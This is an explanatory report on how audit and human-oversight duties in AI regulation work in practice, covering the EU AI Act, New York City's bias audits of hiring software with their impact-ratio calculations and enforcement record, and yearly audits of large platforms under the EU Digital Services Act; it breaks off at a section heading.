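# How audit and human-oversight duties in AI regulation are carried out in practice

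## What audit and human-oversight duties are, and how a law becomes a procedure

In AI regulation, an audit duty requires a company or public body to have an AI system, or the organisation around it, checked against stated criteria. A human-oversight duty requires it to ensure that people can monitor the system and disregard, correct or stop it. New York City requires audits of hiring software, the European Union requires audits of very large online platforms, and Canada requires human involvement in some automated government decisions.

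Laws that require audits or human oversight rarely specify what the auditor must test or what the overseer must be able to do. A technical standard, a guidance note or a company's own manual later supplies those details, and auditors and overseers follow that document in practice.

### Audits and assurance

An audit is a structured check of a system or organisation against stated criteria, ending in a recorded conclusion. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for auditing the companies that build the most capable models, adds that the auditor must be qualified and must work systematically from evidence. The conclusion separates an audit from a risk assessment, which can end in an open list of concerns. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam, Davidovic and colleagues, 2024), whose authors all work for the audit firm BABL AI, argues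 that readers of an audit need an outcome they can act on, such as pass or fail.

They also require the audit criterion, the standard against which the auditor judges, to be a condition that the auditor can verify or observe, and the available evidence has to permit an unambiguous opinion on it. "Lenders must treat applicants fairly" is too vague to qualify, but "The refusal rate for women may not exceed the rate for men by more than five percentage points" is specific enough, whether or not it is a good measure of fairness.

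The terms "audit" and "assurance" have no settled meaning. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) uses "audit" for examinations of the technology and "assurance" for a wider exercise that also covers the organisation's processes. Accountants use "assurance" to mean the confidence that a reader can place in an auditor's conclusion. Reasonable assurance is a high but not absolute level of confidence, and limited assurance is a lower one. An auditor who cannot reach a conclusion issues a disclaimer of opinion. Brundage and colleagues borrow the accounting term "expectations gap" for the difference between what the public thinks an audit guarantees, such as the absence of fraud, and the narrower job that auditors actually have.

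In a first-party audit, or self-check, a company examines its own system. A third-party audit is carried out by a body independent of both the system's maker and its user. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, report that outsiders place little trust in self-checks, partly because companies rarely share the results. For Lam and colleagues, the distinction also depends on safeguards against conflicts of interest. They count an outside contractor's work as self-assessment if there are no such safeguards, but accept an auditor paid by the company if the safeguards are strong.

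Audits differ just as much in what the auditor examines. For a tool that scores loan applicants, an auditor can test it directly by running ten thousand past applications through it and comparing refusal rates, or can read the bank's own report of such a test and check that the bank had a sound procedure and followed it. Lam and colleagues prefer the document check because it costs less in large audits and because they think an auditor who runs the tests lacks the distance to judge them. They concede that direct testing protects better against rubber-stamping. Their argument about distance seems weaker, since an auditor who sees only the client's file depends on the client for every fact in it. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, raise the same problem with audits of AI agents, where the evidence usually consists of logs that the system,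 its provider or its host could have altered.

### Human oversight and its usual forms

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) observes that people often propose human oversight as a safeguard without specifying what it should consist of. The paper defines oversight as a deliberate activity in which one or more people monitor a system's operation and output, and intervene when judgment, set criteria or the law calls for it. This definition came out of a seminar of computer scientists, psychologists, lawyers and philosophers. They measure oversight's effectiveness by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, which is a demanding standard because even a trained and attentive reviewer may not prevent any harm.

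In practice, oversight takes a few recurring forms. Sometimes the system cannot act until a person approves, an arrangement that Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, call a gate. In what they call a switch, the system acts by default while a person watches and can step in. The difference may be a single setting. Loan software has a gate if it pays out only once an officer clicks "approve", and a switch if it pays out after ten minutes unless the officer clicks "stop". Many organisations bring in a person only afterwards, when someone appeals against a decision. An appeal can correct an individual decision, but only if the person affected notices the error and contests it. Another form, periodic review of logs, mostly changes how the system treats later applicants.

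Baum and Laux dispute that a gate is the strongest of these arrangements just because nothing happens without a human. They argue that someone who must approve every file and does so without judging it is a component of the process, and they reserve the term "human oversight" for people who are prepared and in a position to intervene. Laws and companies use the term more loosely, for any arrangement by which people monitor an AI system and can disregard, correct or stop it. That looser sense is more useful for tracing how a law is carried out, but Baum and Laux's warning still applies. One reason people approve without judging is automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output, which the EU's AI Act mentions by name.

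Oversight can also happen at different levels of an organisation. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight of single outputs; systemic oversight of how the system behaves across many tasks, often over days or weeks; and compliance oversight of legal and contractual duties. In a bank, these might be the jobs of a loan officer, a data team and a compliance department. A statute that requires only "oversight" does not specify which kind is required.

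### The EU AI Act in brief

The EU AI Act, in force since August 2024, contains both kinds of duty and sorts AI systems by risk. The European Commission describes four tiers: banned practices such as social scoring; high-risk systems; systems such as chatbots, whose users must be told that they are dealing with a machine; and everything else, for which the Act adds no rules. A high-risk system either has a listed sensitive use, such as credit scoring or sorting job applications, or belongs to a regulated product, such as software for robot-assisted surgery. The main technical duties, including logging, documentation and human oversight, apply to high-risk systems. Before such a system is sold or used, the provider must show in a conformity assessment that it meets these requirements. The provider is whoever develops a system or markets it under its own name, and the deployer is whoever uses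 it. In an example from the European Commission's *Scope and objectives*, the provider is a firm that develops a CV-screening tool and the deployer is a bank that uses it. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) explains that both are responsible for oversight, the provider for designing the system so that oversight is possible and the deployer for organising it. An amendment of July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products.

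### From statute to record

A statute creates a duty, and a ministry or regulator may add secondary rules, which are also binding. Standards bodies write technical specifications, regulators publish guidance, and the company writes a procedure for its staff. The last step is a record, which is usually all that an inspector sees. A more detailed document is not always more binding. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) points out that a statute can create a duty and leave its operation to later rules, while voluntary guidance can explain a practice more fully and yet carry no penalty.

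Suppose a country passes a law requiring any lender that scores applicants by computer to keep the scoring under "effective" human oversight. The law is meant to prevent people from being denied a loan because of a computer's mistake.

The finance ministry needs something it can enforce, so it issues a regulation requiring that a trained employee be able to reverse any automated refusal. This is clearer than "effective", but it changes the duty from achieving a result to giving an employee a power. The regulation also covers only refusals, which leaves out applicants whom the tool wrongly puts in the most expensive interest band.

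Next, a standards committee writes a specification for makers of scoring software. It covers the features a maker controls, which are a screen that displays the main factors behind each score, a button that reverses a refusal, and a log of every decision. The committee cannot require the bank to give anyone time to use the button. The regulator tries to fill that gap with guidance that reviewers should have "sufficient time" and know about automation bias. But the guidance is not binding, and "sufficient" is as open to interpretation as "effective" was.

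The bank has to turn the duty into numbers. Its procedure assigns each reviewer 120 refusals in an eight-hour day, or four minutes each, and requires an online course once a year. The bank may have set the figure at 120 in good faith, because that is what its staff budget allows. A year later an inspector finds the course certificates and a log that records a time, a reviewer's number and the word "confirmed" or "reversed" for every refusal. Reviewers changed or rejected 1% of outputs, a share known as the override rate.

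That figure could come from an excellent tool whose refusals are wrong one time in a hundred, or equally from reviewers who approve nearly every refusal without checking it. To tell the difference, the inspector would need to know which refusals were mistaken, for instance by planting known errors among the files and counting how many the reviewers catch. Nothing in the regulation, the standard or the guidance calls for that.

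Tools for checking compliance with the real AI Act check similar things. *ComplianceAtlas* (2026), a system that searches for gaps automatically, flags logs that lack a timestamp or the operator's identity, compares the stated retention period with the Act's six-month minimum, and checks that staff can disregard, override and reverse an output in time. These checks are sensible, but a bank could pass them all even if its reviewers never read a file. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) argues that a bare log may satisfy part of the duty to keep records without showing that effective oversight was possible for the decision in question.

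There can also be additional layers of guidance between a law and a company's procedure. The AI Act has rules for general-purpose models, the kind that underlie chatbots, and a voluntary code of practice explains these rules in more detail. One commitment in the code covers who in a company is responsible for managing the most serious risks. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets that commitment. It examines the wording, context and purpose, compares practice in other safety-critical industries, and ends with a detailed checklist, but a company that adopts the checklist still has to write its own procedure.

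### Why legislators leave terms open, and what it costs

The European Commission says that the AI Act sets the required results, while standards and codes of practice supply the "operationalisation", so that the rules can suit different uses and new technical solutions.

One strong reason for laws to leave the details open is that AI has such varied uses. A rule that a person must approve every decision might suit loans, but Baum and Laux describe a car braking in an emergency, where no human could step in fast enough and oversight has to mean setting the braking limits beforehand. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, add that the overseer of a self-driving vehicle needs sustained vigilance, while someone who oversees hiring or credit scoring may need training in moral reasoning. Ordinary rulemaking also often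 moves more slowly than the systems it governs, as Prabhakar and colleagues note, and legislators and regulators may lack the knowledge to write the details. Brundage and colleagues argue for private auditors partly because they think society should not rely on governments alone for technical expertise and agility.

These reasons justify a broad statute, but they do less to justify leaving a term for each company to define, because a rule that covers only credit scoring could be quite specific. Much therefore depends on the people who write the rules between the statute and the company's procedures. For the AI Act's articles on logging, transparency and oversight, *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) identifies the relevant text as a draft European standard, prEN 18229-1. The European Ombudsman has called for more openness in how such standards are developed (*Commission asked to enhance transparency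 around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

The most immediate problem is uncertainty. Langer and colleagues expect it to affect small businesses most, because they have no compliance department and may put off using AI. Auditors face uncertainty too, and Lam and colleagues warn that without agreed procedures, their work will vary in quality and they may be liable for false assurance.

Langer and colleagues argue that without concrete standards, virtually any form of oversight could count as compliant, and a company could defend whatever it did, in hindsight, as the best possible option. If a customer complains, the invented bank can reply that its reviewers had the power, the button and the training that the rules called for, and that nobody had set a limit below 120 files a day. It could give the same reply if the reviewers had handled 240. *The European Union's AI Act*, a chapter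 in a Cambridge handbook, goes further, arguing that the Act hands critical regulatory tasks largely to providers without adequate oversight.

### Four questions for every case

Regimes as different as a city ordinance and an EU regulation can be compared by asking who sets the criterion, what evidence the law requires, who chooses and pays the checker, and what happens after a failure.

The legislature that passes a law often doesn't set the criterion for meeting it. In the loan example, parliament required "effective" oversight, and the bank chose the figure of 120 as the criterion.

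The choice between documents and tests as evidence is even starker for human oversight. Langer and colleagues contrast checklists, with items such as whether a stop button exists or staff have been trained, with experiments in which overseers work with a system for a set time and researchers count the faulty outputs they catch. A checklist is easy to complete but may reveal nothing about whether oversight works. An experiment measures oversight directly, but it needs specialists, its results may not carry over to another workplace, and nobody has settled how often to repeat it. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two, with an experiment where the checklist leaves doubt.

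Who chooses and pays an auditor matters because an auditor who gives a client a failing result may lose that client. Ghanem and Al-Bander grade independence from 0 to 3. Self-review scores 0, review by a second team in the same reporting line scores 1, and review by a separate firm that the audited company pays scores 2. They place most of today's third-party algorithm audits at 2. A score of 3 requires an auditor whom someone else appoints and pays and who has enforceable rights of access. Companies also pay their own financial auditors, under safeguards, so client payment alone does not disqualify an auditor. Brundage and colleagues still call for urgent work on alternatives.

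A company can fail by skipping its audit or by doing badly in it, and a law can punish the omission but attach no consequence to the bad result. An auditor may also decline to give an opinion, which leaves the regulator with neither a pass nor a fail. Failures of human oversight can be hard even to identify, because if the bank's reviewers confirm a wrongful refusal, the log entry looks the same as it would for a correct one.

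## New York City's bias audits of hiring software

In July 2023 New York City became the first jurisdiction in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithmic systems, according to *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024). The requirement covers programs that score, rank or sort people who apply for a job or a promotion. It comes from the New York City Council's *Local Law 144* (2021), which is only four pages long. Most of the detail is in rules that the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law, wrote over the following year and a half.

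### Which tools the law covers and what employers must do

The law covers software whose scores, classifications or recommendations employers use to "substantially assist or replace" human discretion in screening candidates. DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) narrows that phrase to cases where the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached by other means.

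Coverage therefore depends on both what a tool does and how an employer uses it. A retailer that gives a résumé scorer 40% of the weight in its hiring decisions, and splits the rest equally between work history and a phone interview, needs an audit. A second retailer using the same scorer does not need one if it gives the score 30% and the other two criteria 35% each, even if applicants with low scores hardly ever get through.

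A covered employer may use the tool only if an independent auditor has audited it within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the audit on its website, including the source of the data and the results for each group. At least ten business days before using the tool, the employer must also tell candidates who live in the city that it will use the tool and which qualifications and characteristics the tool will assess.

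DCWP's rule and guidance made the statute's notice duty lighter. The notice must allow a candidate to request an alternative selection process, but under DCWP's rule the employer need not provide one. Employers must also wait ten business days between giving notice and using the tool. This worried NYU Langone Health, a hospital group, whose comment on DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)*, the web page for the draft rule, reported 368,536 applications for 12,796 posts in one year. But according to DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a set of answers to common questions, an employer can post one general notice on its website, wait ten business days, and then use the tool for any vacancy without waiting again.

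The employer or the tool's vendor chooses and pays the auditor. DCWP's rule excludes anyone who helped to develop, distribute or use the tool, who works for the employer or vendor during the audit, or who has a direct or material indirect financial interest in either. The audit fee evidently doesn't count as such an interest. The city has no list of approved auditors. This arrangement scores 2 on Ghanem and Al-Bander's independence scale, which runs from 0 to 3. During the consultation, one member of the public warned DCWP that auditors would have their own economic interests and might favour large clients, and asked the city to regulate auditors too. The final rule regulates them only through its test of independence.

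The penalty is up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one. Each day of unlawful use is a separate violation. Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year, which is 365 days at the top rate. The actual maximum may be higher, because a missing notice is also a separate violation and the law does not make clear whether to count violations by tool, job posting or applicant.

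These penalties are for using a tool without an audit, a published summary or a notice. A bad result carries no penalty, and DCWP's guidance confirms that the law requires no particular action in response to one. An employer whose tool advances men at three times the rate of women complies with Local Law 144 as long as it publishes the figures. Laws against discrimination still apply, and DCWP refers discrimination complaints to the city's Commission on Human Rights. But Lam and colleagues consider it essential that an audit have a criterion that lets the auditor reach a conclusion, and this audit lacks one because the law prescribes what to measure without setting a pass mark.

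### How auditors calculate the impact ratio

A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants whom the tool moves forward. Its impact ratio is that rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 men and 40 women advance. The selection rates are 50% and 40%, so the men's impact ratio is 1 and the women's is 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8.

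The figure of 0.8 matters in American employment practice because of the four-fifths rule in federal guidelines from 1978. Under this rule, federal agencies generally regard a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces many federal workplace civil rights laws, calls the rule "merely a rule of thumb", and it is not the legal test for discrimination. Local Law 144 doesn't adopt the rule, but its audits produce the ratio needed to apply it.

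Many tools score each applicant and leave the selection to the employer. To audit such a tool, the auditor finds the median score of the whole sample and calculates the share of each group that scored above it. This share, called the scoring rate, replaces the selection rate in the impact ratio. Gerchick and colleagues call the median unrealistic because employers set their own cut-offs. For example, if 100 men and 100 women take a test and 50 of each score above the median, the auditor reports an impact ratio of 1. But if the employer interviews only the top 20 and 15 of those are men, then 5% of the women and 15% of the men get an interview, and the ratio at that cut-off is 0.33.

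The auditor repeats the calculation by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by each combination of the two. With two sexes and seven racial or ethnic categories, a complete audit has 23 ratios. The audit does not cover age, disability or pregnancy. Gerchick and colleagues, citing earlier research on the public comments, link this omission to industry lobbying.

Some of the combined groups are very small. DCWP's rule includes a sample audit of a résumé screener with about 2,600 applicants, in which only Native American women have a ratio below 0.8. The tool selected 7 of 17, which gives a ratio of 0.79, and one more selection would have raised it to 0.90. An auditor may leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, as this one does. But a percentage threshold does little to exclude small groups when there are few applicants. DCWP's other sample audit, of a tool that scores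 "culture fit", has only 168 applicants, so even a group of four people exceeds 2%. In that sample, Asian women have a ratio of 0.33 because 3 of 12 scored above the median, compared with 12 of 16 Hispanic men. DCWP includes the figure in a complete audit and does not suggest that the employer should act on it.

Missing data cause a larger problem. Some applicants decline to state their sex or race, and DCWP does not allow auditors to infer it. Auditors must report the number of these applicants but leave them out of the ratios. If 20 applicants of unknown sex join the 100 men and 100 women in the first example, the published ratio for women is still 0.8.

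Gerchick and colleagues work out how far such a figure could be from the truth. Take a group with *a* known applicants, of whom the tool selected *s*, and let *x* be the number of people whose group is unknown. The group's selection rate then has these bounds:

s ÷ (a + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (s + x) ÷ (a + x)

This group's selection rate would be lowest if everyone of unknown sex belonged to it and the tool rejected them all, and highest if the tool selected them all instead. Dividing these two bounds by the selection rate of the most selected group, here 50% for men, gives the range for the impact ratio.

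| Assumption about the 20 applicants of unknown sex | Women selected | Selection rate | Women's impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out, as in the published audit | 40 of 100 | 40% | 0.80 |
| All women, all rejected | 40 of 120 | 33% | 0.67 |
| All women, all selected | 60 of 120 | 50% | 1.00 |
| Half women, all of those rejected | 40 of 110 | 36% | 0.73 |
| Half women, all of those selected | 50 of 110 | 45% | 0.91 |

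The women's ratio could lie anywhere from 0.67, a clear breach of the four-fifths rule, to 1, which is exact parity. Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that the missing people are unlikely to all come from one group. The last two rows use a milder assumption, that women are as common among the unknown applicants as among the known ones, and the range still includes values above and below 0.8.

### What the published audits contain

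DCWP keeps no public collection of audits, so Gerchick and colleagues had to search for them, which took six researchers hundreds of hours. They found that some employers had erased an old audit by posting the new one at the same web address. They collected 44 reports, published between July 2023 and early November 2024 by 31 employers and vendors. The reports contained 116 audits, each covering one tool for one kind of job. The researchers found audits for about 2% of the Fortune 500. According to an industry survey, more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants, which often includes automated screening.

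At least one impact ratio was below 0.8 in 53% of the audits. All the low ratios came from comparisons by race or by race and sex combined, and none from sex alone. In 41% of the sets of results with a low ratio, a non-White group's rate was less than four-fifths of the rate for White applicants; the rest showed no clear pattern. Because an audit can include up to 23 ratios, and some groups are as small as those in DCWP's samples, one low ratio is weak evidence of discrimination. Ratios above 0.8 are not much stronger evidence of fairness, mostly because of the data used to calculate them.

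In 83% of the audits, race or sex was missing for some applicants, and in several it was missing for far more applicants than it was known for. Gerchick and colleagues applied their bounds wherever an audit disclosed the number of unknowns, and found that 70% of the impact ratios could be below 0.8 if all the missing people came from the group in question, and 28% if the missing people resembled the known ones. Many of the published ratios therefore can't be used to tell whether a tool meets the four-fifths rule, the comparison most readers would want to make. Neither percentage is an estimate of how many tools actually fall below 0.8.

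A second difficulty is that the data often come from several employers. DCWP's rule allows this if the employer relying on the audit has contributed its own records or has never used the tool before. The employers need not be hiring for similar jobs. The combined figures can therefore hide the results of the employer a candidate is applying to. Suppose a tool has advanced 5,000 of 10,000 men and 5,000 of 10,000 women across a pool of employers. Another employer then adds its own records, in which 50 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women advanced. Its own ratio for women is 0.4, but the ratio for the enlarged pool is 0.99, and the employer is allowed to post that figure on its website. Gerchick and colleagues often could not tell how much of an employer's own data was in its audit.

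If there are too few records of real use for a "statistically significant" audit, an auditor may also use "test data", meaning any other data. DCWP has not defined "statistically significant" and sets no requirements for producing test data, explaining that this leaves room for best practices to develop. About 16% of the reports used test data. One auditor produced the applicants' scores with a random number function in Python. Random scores tend towards equal rates for every group, so an audit of this kind provides no information about the hiring tool. Another set of test data gave every group exactly the same selection rate. DCWP's guidance also offers test data as a solution for employers that do not collect demographic data, such as race or sex, from applicants. These employers can therefore obtain an audit without any evidence about their real candidates.

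Auditors differed even in how they calculated the impact ratio, the most precisely defined part of the regime. The divisor is the highest group's rate, so no ratio should exceed 1, but 54% of the audits contained one that did. Most of these were DCI Consulting Group's audits of tools from the vendor HireVue, and DCI's way of combining data sometimes led it to compare groups with one that did not have the highest rate. In another case, the auditor seems to have chosen the comparison group only from groups that made up more than 2% of the data. The choice of comparison group changes the other groups' ratios. If a small group advances at 60%, men at 50% and women at 40%, the women's ratio is 0.67 when compared with the small group, as the rule requires, but 0.8 when compared with men.

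Many reports also left out information that the law plainly requires. The date the employer began using the tool was missing from 86% of the audits. Gerchick and colleagues could find a 2024 successor for 13 of the 25 reports from 2023, although an employer that had stopped using its tool would not need one.

The law provides no verdict on the tools audited, so some companies issued their own. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured that its screening features "are not influenced by any biases". One dashboard marked every result for a tool green based only on test data. One auditor said tools had "passed" various standards, in some cases with demographic data missing for the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which this auditor had failed a tool on any point. The examples they cite are audits by BABL AI, the firm that employs Lam and colleagues.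 The evidence often could not support a clear pass or fail, and without that support such a result is not useful to readers.

### Employers that publish nothing

The first large study of the law found that few employers published an audit. In October and November 2023, 155 students working with Wright and colleagues searched the websites of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each, roughly as a determined job applicant might. They found 18 audit reports, or 13 after removing duplicates, and 13 notices to candidates. Only 11 employers had published both. Of the 267 employers with open jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit report.

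The sample came mostly from companies that hire Cornell University graduates, so it over-represents professional jobs. It also included employers whose audits the researchers had already found in a pilot study, which probably made publishing audits look more common than it was.

Wright and colleagues explain why these figures can't show that some 95% of the employers were breaking the law. An employer with no audit on its website may not use such a tool, or may give the tool's score too little weight for the law to apply. It may never have heard of the law. It may be waiting for an auditor, may have hidden the report deep in its website, or may have decided that publishing is too risky. Outsiders can't tell these cases apart or know whether the law applies to a given employer, so Wright and colleagues call a missing report "null compliance" rather than non-compliance. Some of these employers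 may well have been breaking the law.

The answers to a follow-up survey fit this account. Of the 26 employers that replied, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One of the other three had stopped using its tools for jobs in New York. A different employer had published an audit with a long disclaimer in which it argued that the law did not cover its tool.

An employer has good reason not to publish a ratio below 0.8, because it could help the EEOC or a rejected applicant build a discrimination case, and the damages could far exceed the city's fines. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said that some clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post the results. They also said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, violate the four-fifths rule. Yet only nine of the 386 ratios in the published reports were below 0.8. That gap is what one would expect if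 employers withhold bad results, though Wright and colleagues caution that their data do not prove it.

Wright and colleagues counted nine individual low ratios, while Gerchick and colleagues found that 53% of audits had at least one low ratio among as many as 23. The two results are easier to reconcile because the studies counted different things and the later one had a much larger sample.

Local Law 144 is also meant to work by letting applicants avoid employers with biased tools. Trained students often failed to find the documents within half an hour, and Wright and colleagues judged that none of the reports explained enough to help someone decide whether to apply. Even an applicant who understood the ratios could not compare the tool with human reviewers, because employers do not have to publish figures on those reviewers' bias.

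Wright and colleagues propose defining the covered tools by their function, so that any tool that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking needs an audit, however much weight the employer gives the result. This would remove most of the ambiguity about which tools are covered. Gerchick and colleagues propose that employers register an audit with the enforcing agency before they use a tool, which would give the agency a list to check.

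### Enforcement and the Comptroller's review

The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) has relied mainly on complaints to enforce Local Law 144. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits state and local agencies, published a review of DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller judged the system ineffective. DCWP had received two complaints in that period, according to the blog post *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*.

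The low number may partly reflect how hard it was to complain. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that when the Comptroller's staff made test calls to 311, the city's telephone line for public services, 75% of the calls never reached DCWP. The blog post gives the numbers as 9 of 12. The operator told one caller to complain to the employer that had allegedly broken the law, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Better call handling would not solve the whole problem, because applicants who receive no notice usually cannot know that a tool scored their application. The worst violations are therefore the least likely to produce a complaint.

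DCWP had also checked 32 companies on its own initiative and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff examined the same 32 and identified 17 potential violations, involving audit quality, auditor independence, data and methods, and the publication of results. DCWP had an "Enforcement Workbook" for such reviews and an arrangement for technical help from the city's Office of Technology and Innovation, but used neither. Nobody has fully investigated the 17 potential violations, so the comparison is better evidence of how closely each agency looked than of how many employers broke the law. The 32 companies came from lists of published audits compiled by Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union. Neither agency therefore checked companies that had published nothing, the employers that null compliance makes hardest to assess.

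In the city's reply, as summarised by Timko and Schmidt, DCWP said that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to give complainants clearer instructions, track complaints properly, check whether employers renew their audits each year, and use the city's technical office. It declined to research why complaints were so rare, set up a process for finding violations without a complaint, or fully investigate the potential violations that the Comptroller had identified, though it might look at some of them.

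DCWP's refusals matter more than its promises because they leave the basic method unchanged. Its point about the lack of evidence is weak because its main source of evidence was a complaint line that mostly failed the Comptroller's test. According to Timko and Schmidt's account of the review, the law allows DCWP to investigate proactively, but it has rarely done so. Wright and colleagues had thought the law gave DCWP no such power.

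Timko and Schmidt and the law firm DLA Piper agree in their accounts of the Comptroller's findings, but both have a commercial interest in persuading employers that stricter enforcement is coming. Timko and Schmidt write for the blog of DCI Consulting Group, which sells bias audits and produced 20% of the reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected. Their post invites readers to contact DCI about audits. DLA Piper advises employers on compliance.

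Signs of tougher enforcement of Local Law 144 are hard to find in 2026. DCWP did become more active after Mayor Zohran Mamdani took office in January and chose Sam Levine, a former Federal Trade Commission official, to run it. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a November alert from the law firm WilmerHale, describes more aggressive enforcement and a larger budget and staff. But the agency's first priorities were hidden fees and subscription traps, according to Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026). The AI rule it proposed in October would give customers the option of talking to a person instead of a customer-service chatbot, as Sundaram (2026) reports in *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots*. The New York City Council's *Local Law 25* (2026) orders a study of how hiring tools and other algorithms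 affect the city's own employees, but does not change Local Law 144. Cunningham and Witt (2026), in *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*, reviewed Local Law 144 in August and mentioned no fine and no change to its rules since the Comptroller's report, though they warned employers that the lack of visible enforcement does not mean the risk is low.

Other states regulate AI in hiring differently. Since January 2026, Illinois has made it a civil rights violation to use AI in employment decisions in a way that has a discriminatory effect. Connecticut's law, which takes effect in October 2027, draws on New York's, according to Cunningham and Witt, but requires only disclosure and notice, not an audit. A court hearing a discrimination claim there may still consider whether the employer tested its tool for bias.

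## Yearly audits of large platforms under the EU Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online platforms, requires auditors to decide whether a platform complies with each of its duties. New York's law requires no such verdict, but it does give auditors a formula, which the DSA does not. In practice, DSA auditors have relied heavily on definitions that the platforms wrote themselves.

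The audits apply to "very large" platforms and search engines, those used every month by at least 10% of the EU's population, or about 45 million people. They include services run by Meta, Google, TikTok, Temu and Booking.com (Peers 2026, *Digital Services Act*). The European Commission designates these services and enforces the DSA against them, while national authorities deal with smaller platforms.

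Much of what the auditors examine is AI, including the recommender systems that choose what each user sees. Articles 27 and 38 of the DSA require platforms to disclose the main parameters of these systems and to offer at least one version that does not profile the user. Article 34 requires a yearly assessment of "systemic risks", such as the spread of illegal content, and Article 35 requires measures to reduce them. Both articles cover risks that come from algorithms.

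On 31 August 2026 the Commission also designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine. *ChatGPT, Roblox, Reddit designated under EU digital rulebook* (Brandstätter and Tar, 2026) reports that it is the first standalone AI service the Commission directly supervises under the DSA. The law firm Slaughter and May, in *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* (2026), counts 28 designated services and writes that the newest three must comply by January 2027. ChatGPT's first audit report would then be due about a year later. The audit will cover the service, since other rules govern outside evaluation of the models.

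### From contract to verdict

Article 37 of the DSA requires an audit at least once a year, at the platform's expense. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) sets out the procedure.

The platform picks the auditor and has to check that the auditor is independent. The auditor may not sell the platform other services connected with the audited matters, such as compliance advice or content moderation, in the 12 months before the audit or the 12 months after it. Its fee may not depend on the result, and it may not audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row. A firm that audits the company's financial accounts may still take the job. This arrangement scores 2 out of 3 on Ghanem and Al-Bander's independence scale, the same as New York's, but the DSA's auditors have much stronger rights of access.

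Before the auditor starts checking, the platform must hand over a description of its internal controls for each duty, the measurements it has taken, and the benchmarks it uses to decide whether it complies. It must also explain its algorithms and how they interact. The auditor can then demand any data it needs, including personal data, and access to staff, premises, computer systems and test environments.

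The auditor next sets an audit criterion for each duty, along with a materiality threshold (the amount of deviation it will tolerate). Under the regulation, it defines the criteria "on the basis of" the information the platform provided, including the benchmarks. Auditors and their critics interpret that phrase very differently.

For each duty, the auditor also estimates how likely that kind of service is to breach it, how likely the platform's own controls are to miss a problem, and how likely the auditor is to miss it too. The auditor therefore needs more evidence on the protection of minors for a video app popular with children than for a hotel-booking site.

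Auditors can gather evidence through controls-based or substantive testing. Suppose a platform must send a confirmation whenever someone reports illegal content. In a controls-based test, the auditor would check that the platform has an alarm for failed confirmations, that the alarm works and that someone responds to it. In a substantive test, the auditor might take 200 reports and count how many were confirmed. Good controls offer some assurance about the whole year, but only a substantive test can reveal a failure that the alarm was not designed to detect.

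Auditors in the second round, published in late 2025, used both kinds of testing. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026), a review by a firm that also conducts these audits, notes that Booking.com's auditor relied mainly on substantive testing and that Zalando's auditor never found the company's controls sufficient to support an opinion. Some auditors did not specify their approach for each duty.

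The regulation requires auditors to test the platform's controls and analyse evidence of compliance for every duty. Direct tests of an algorithm are compulsory only if the auditor has "reasonable doubts" about the information it has assessed, or decides that such tests are necessary. Doubts can arise from the auditor's scepticism, from official guidance and reports, or from events during the audit, such as a crisis. In the preamble, the Commission writes that audits of algorithms should include tests, and it suggests reproducing the platform's accuracy figures, scraping data from the live service and trying to defeat its safeguards. But a preamble creates no duties, so an auditor without such doubts may skip these tests.

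For each duty, the auditor must reach a conclusion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative" with reasonable assurance. An auditor who cannot reach reasonable assurance must explain why. A single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. If the result is not fully positive, the auditor adds recommendations, and the platform has one month to reply in an "audit implementation report", where it describes what it will do or justifies a refusal. The platform must publish the audit within three months of receiving it but may redact confidential parts.

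A negative audit opinion carries no automatic penalty. The Commission can fine a platform, but it bases any fine on its own legal findings and uses the audit only as background, as Albert explains in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*.

### Criteria that the platforms wrote

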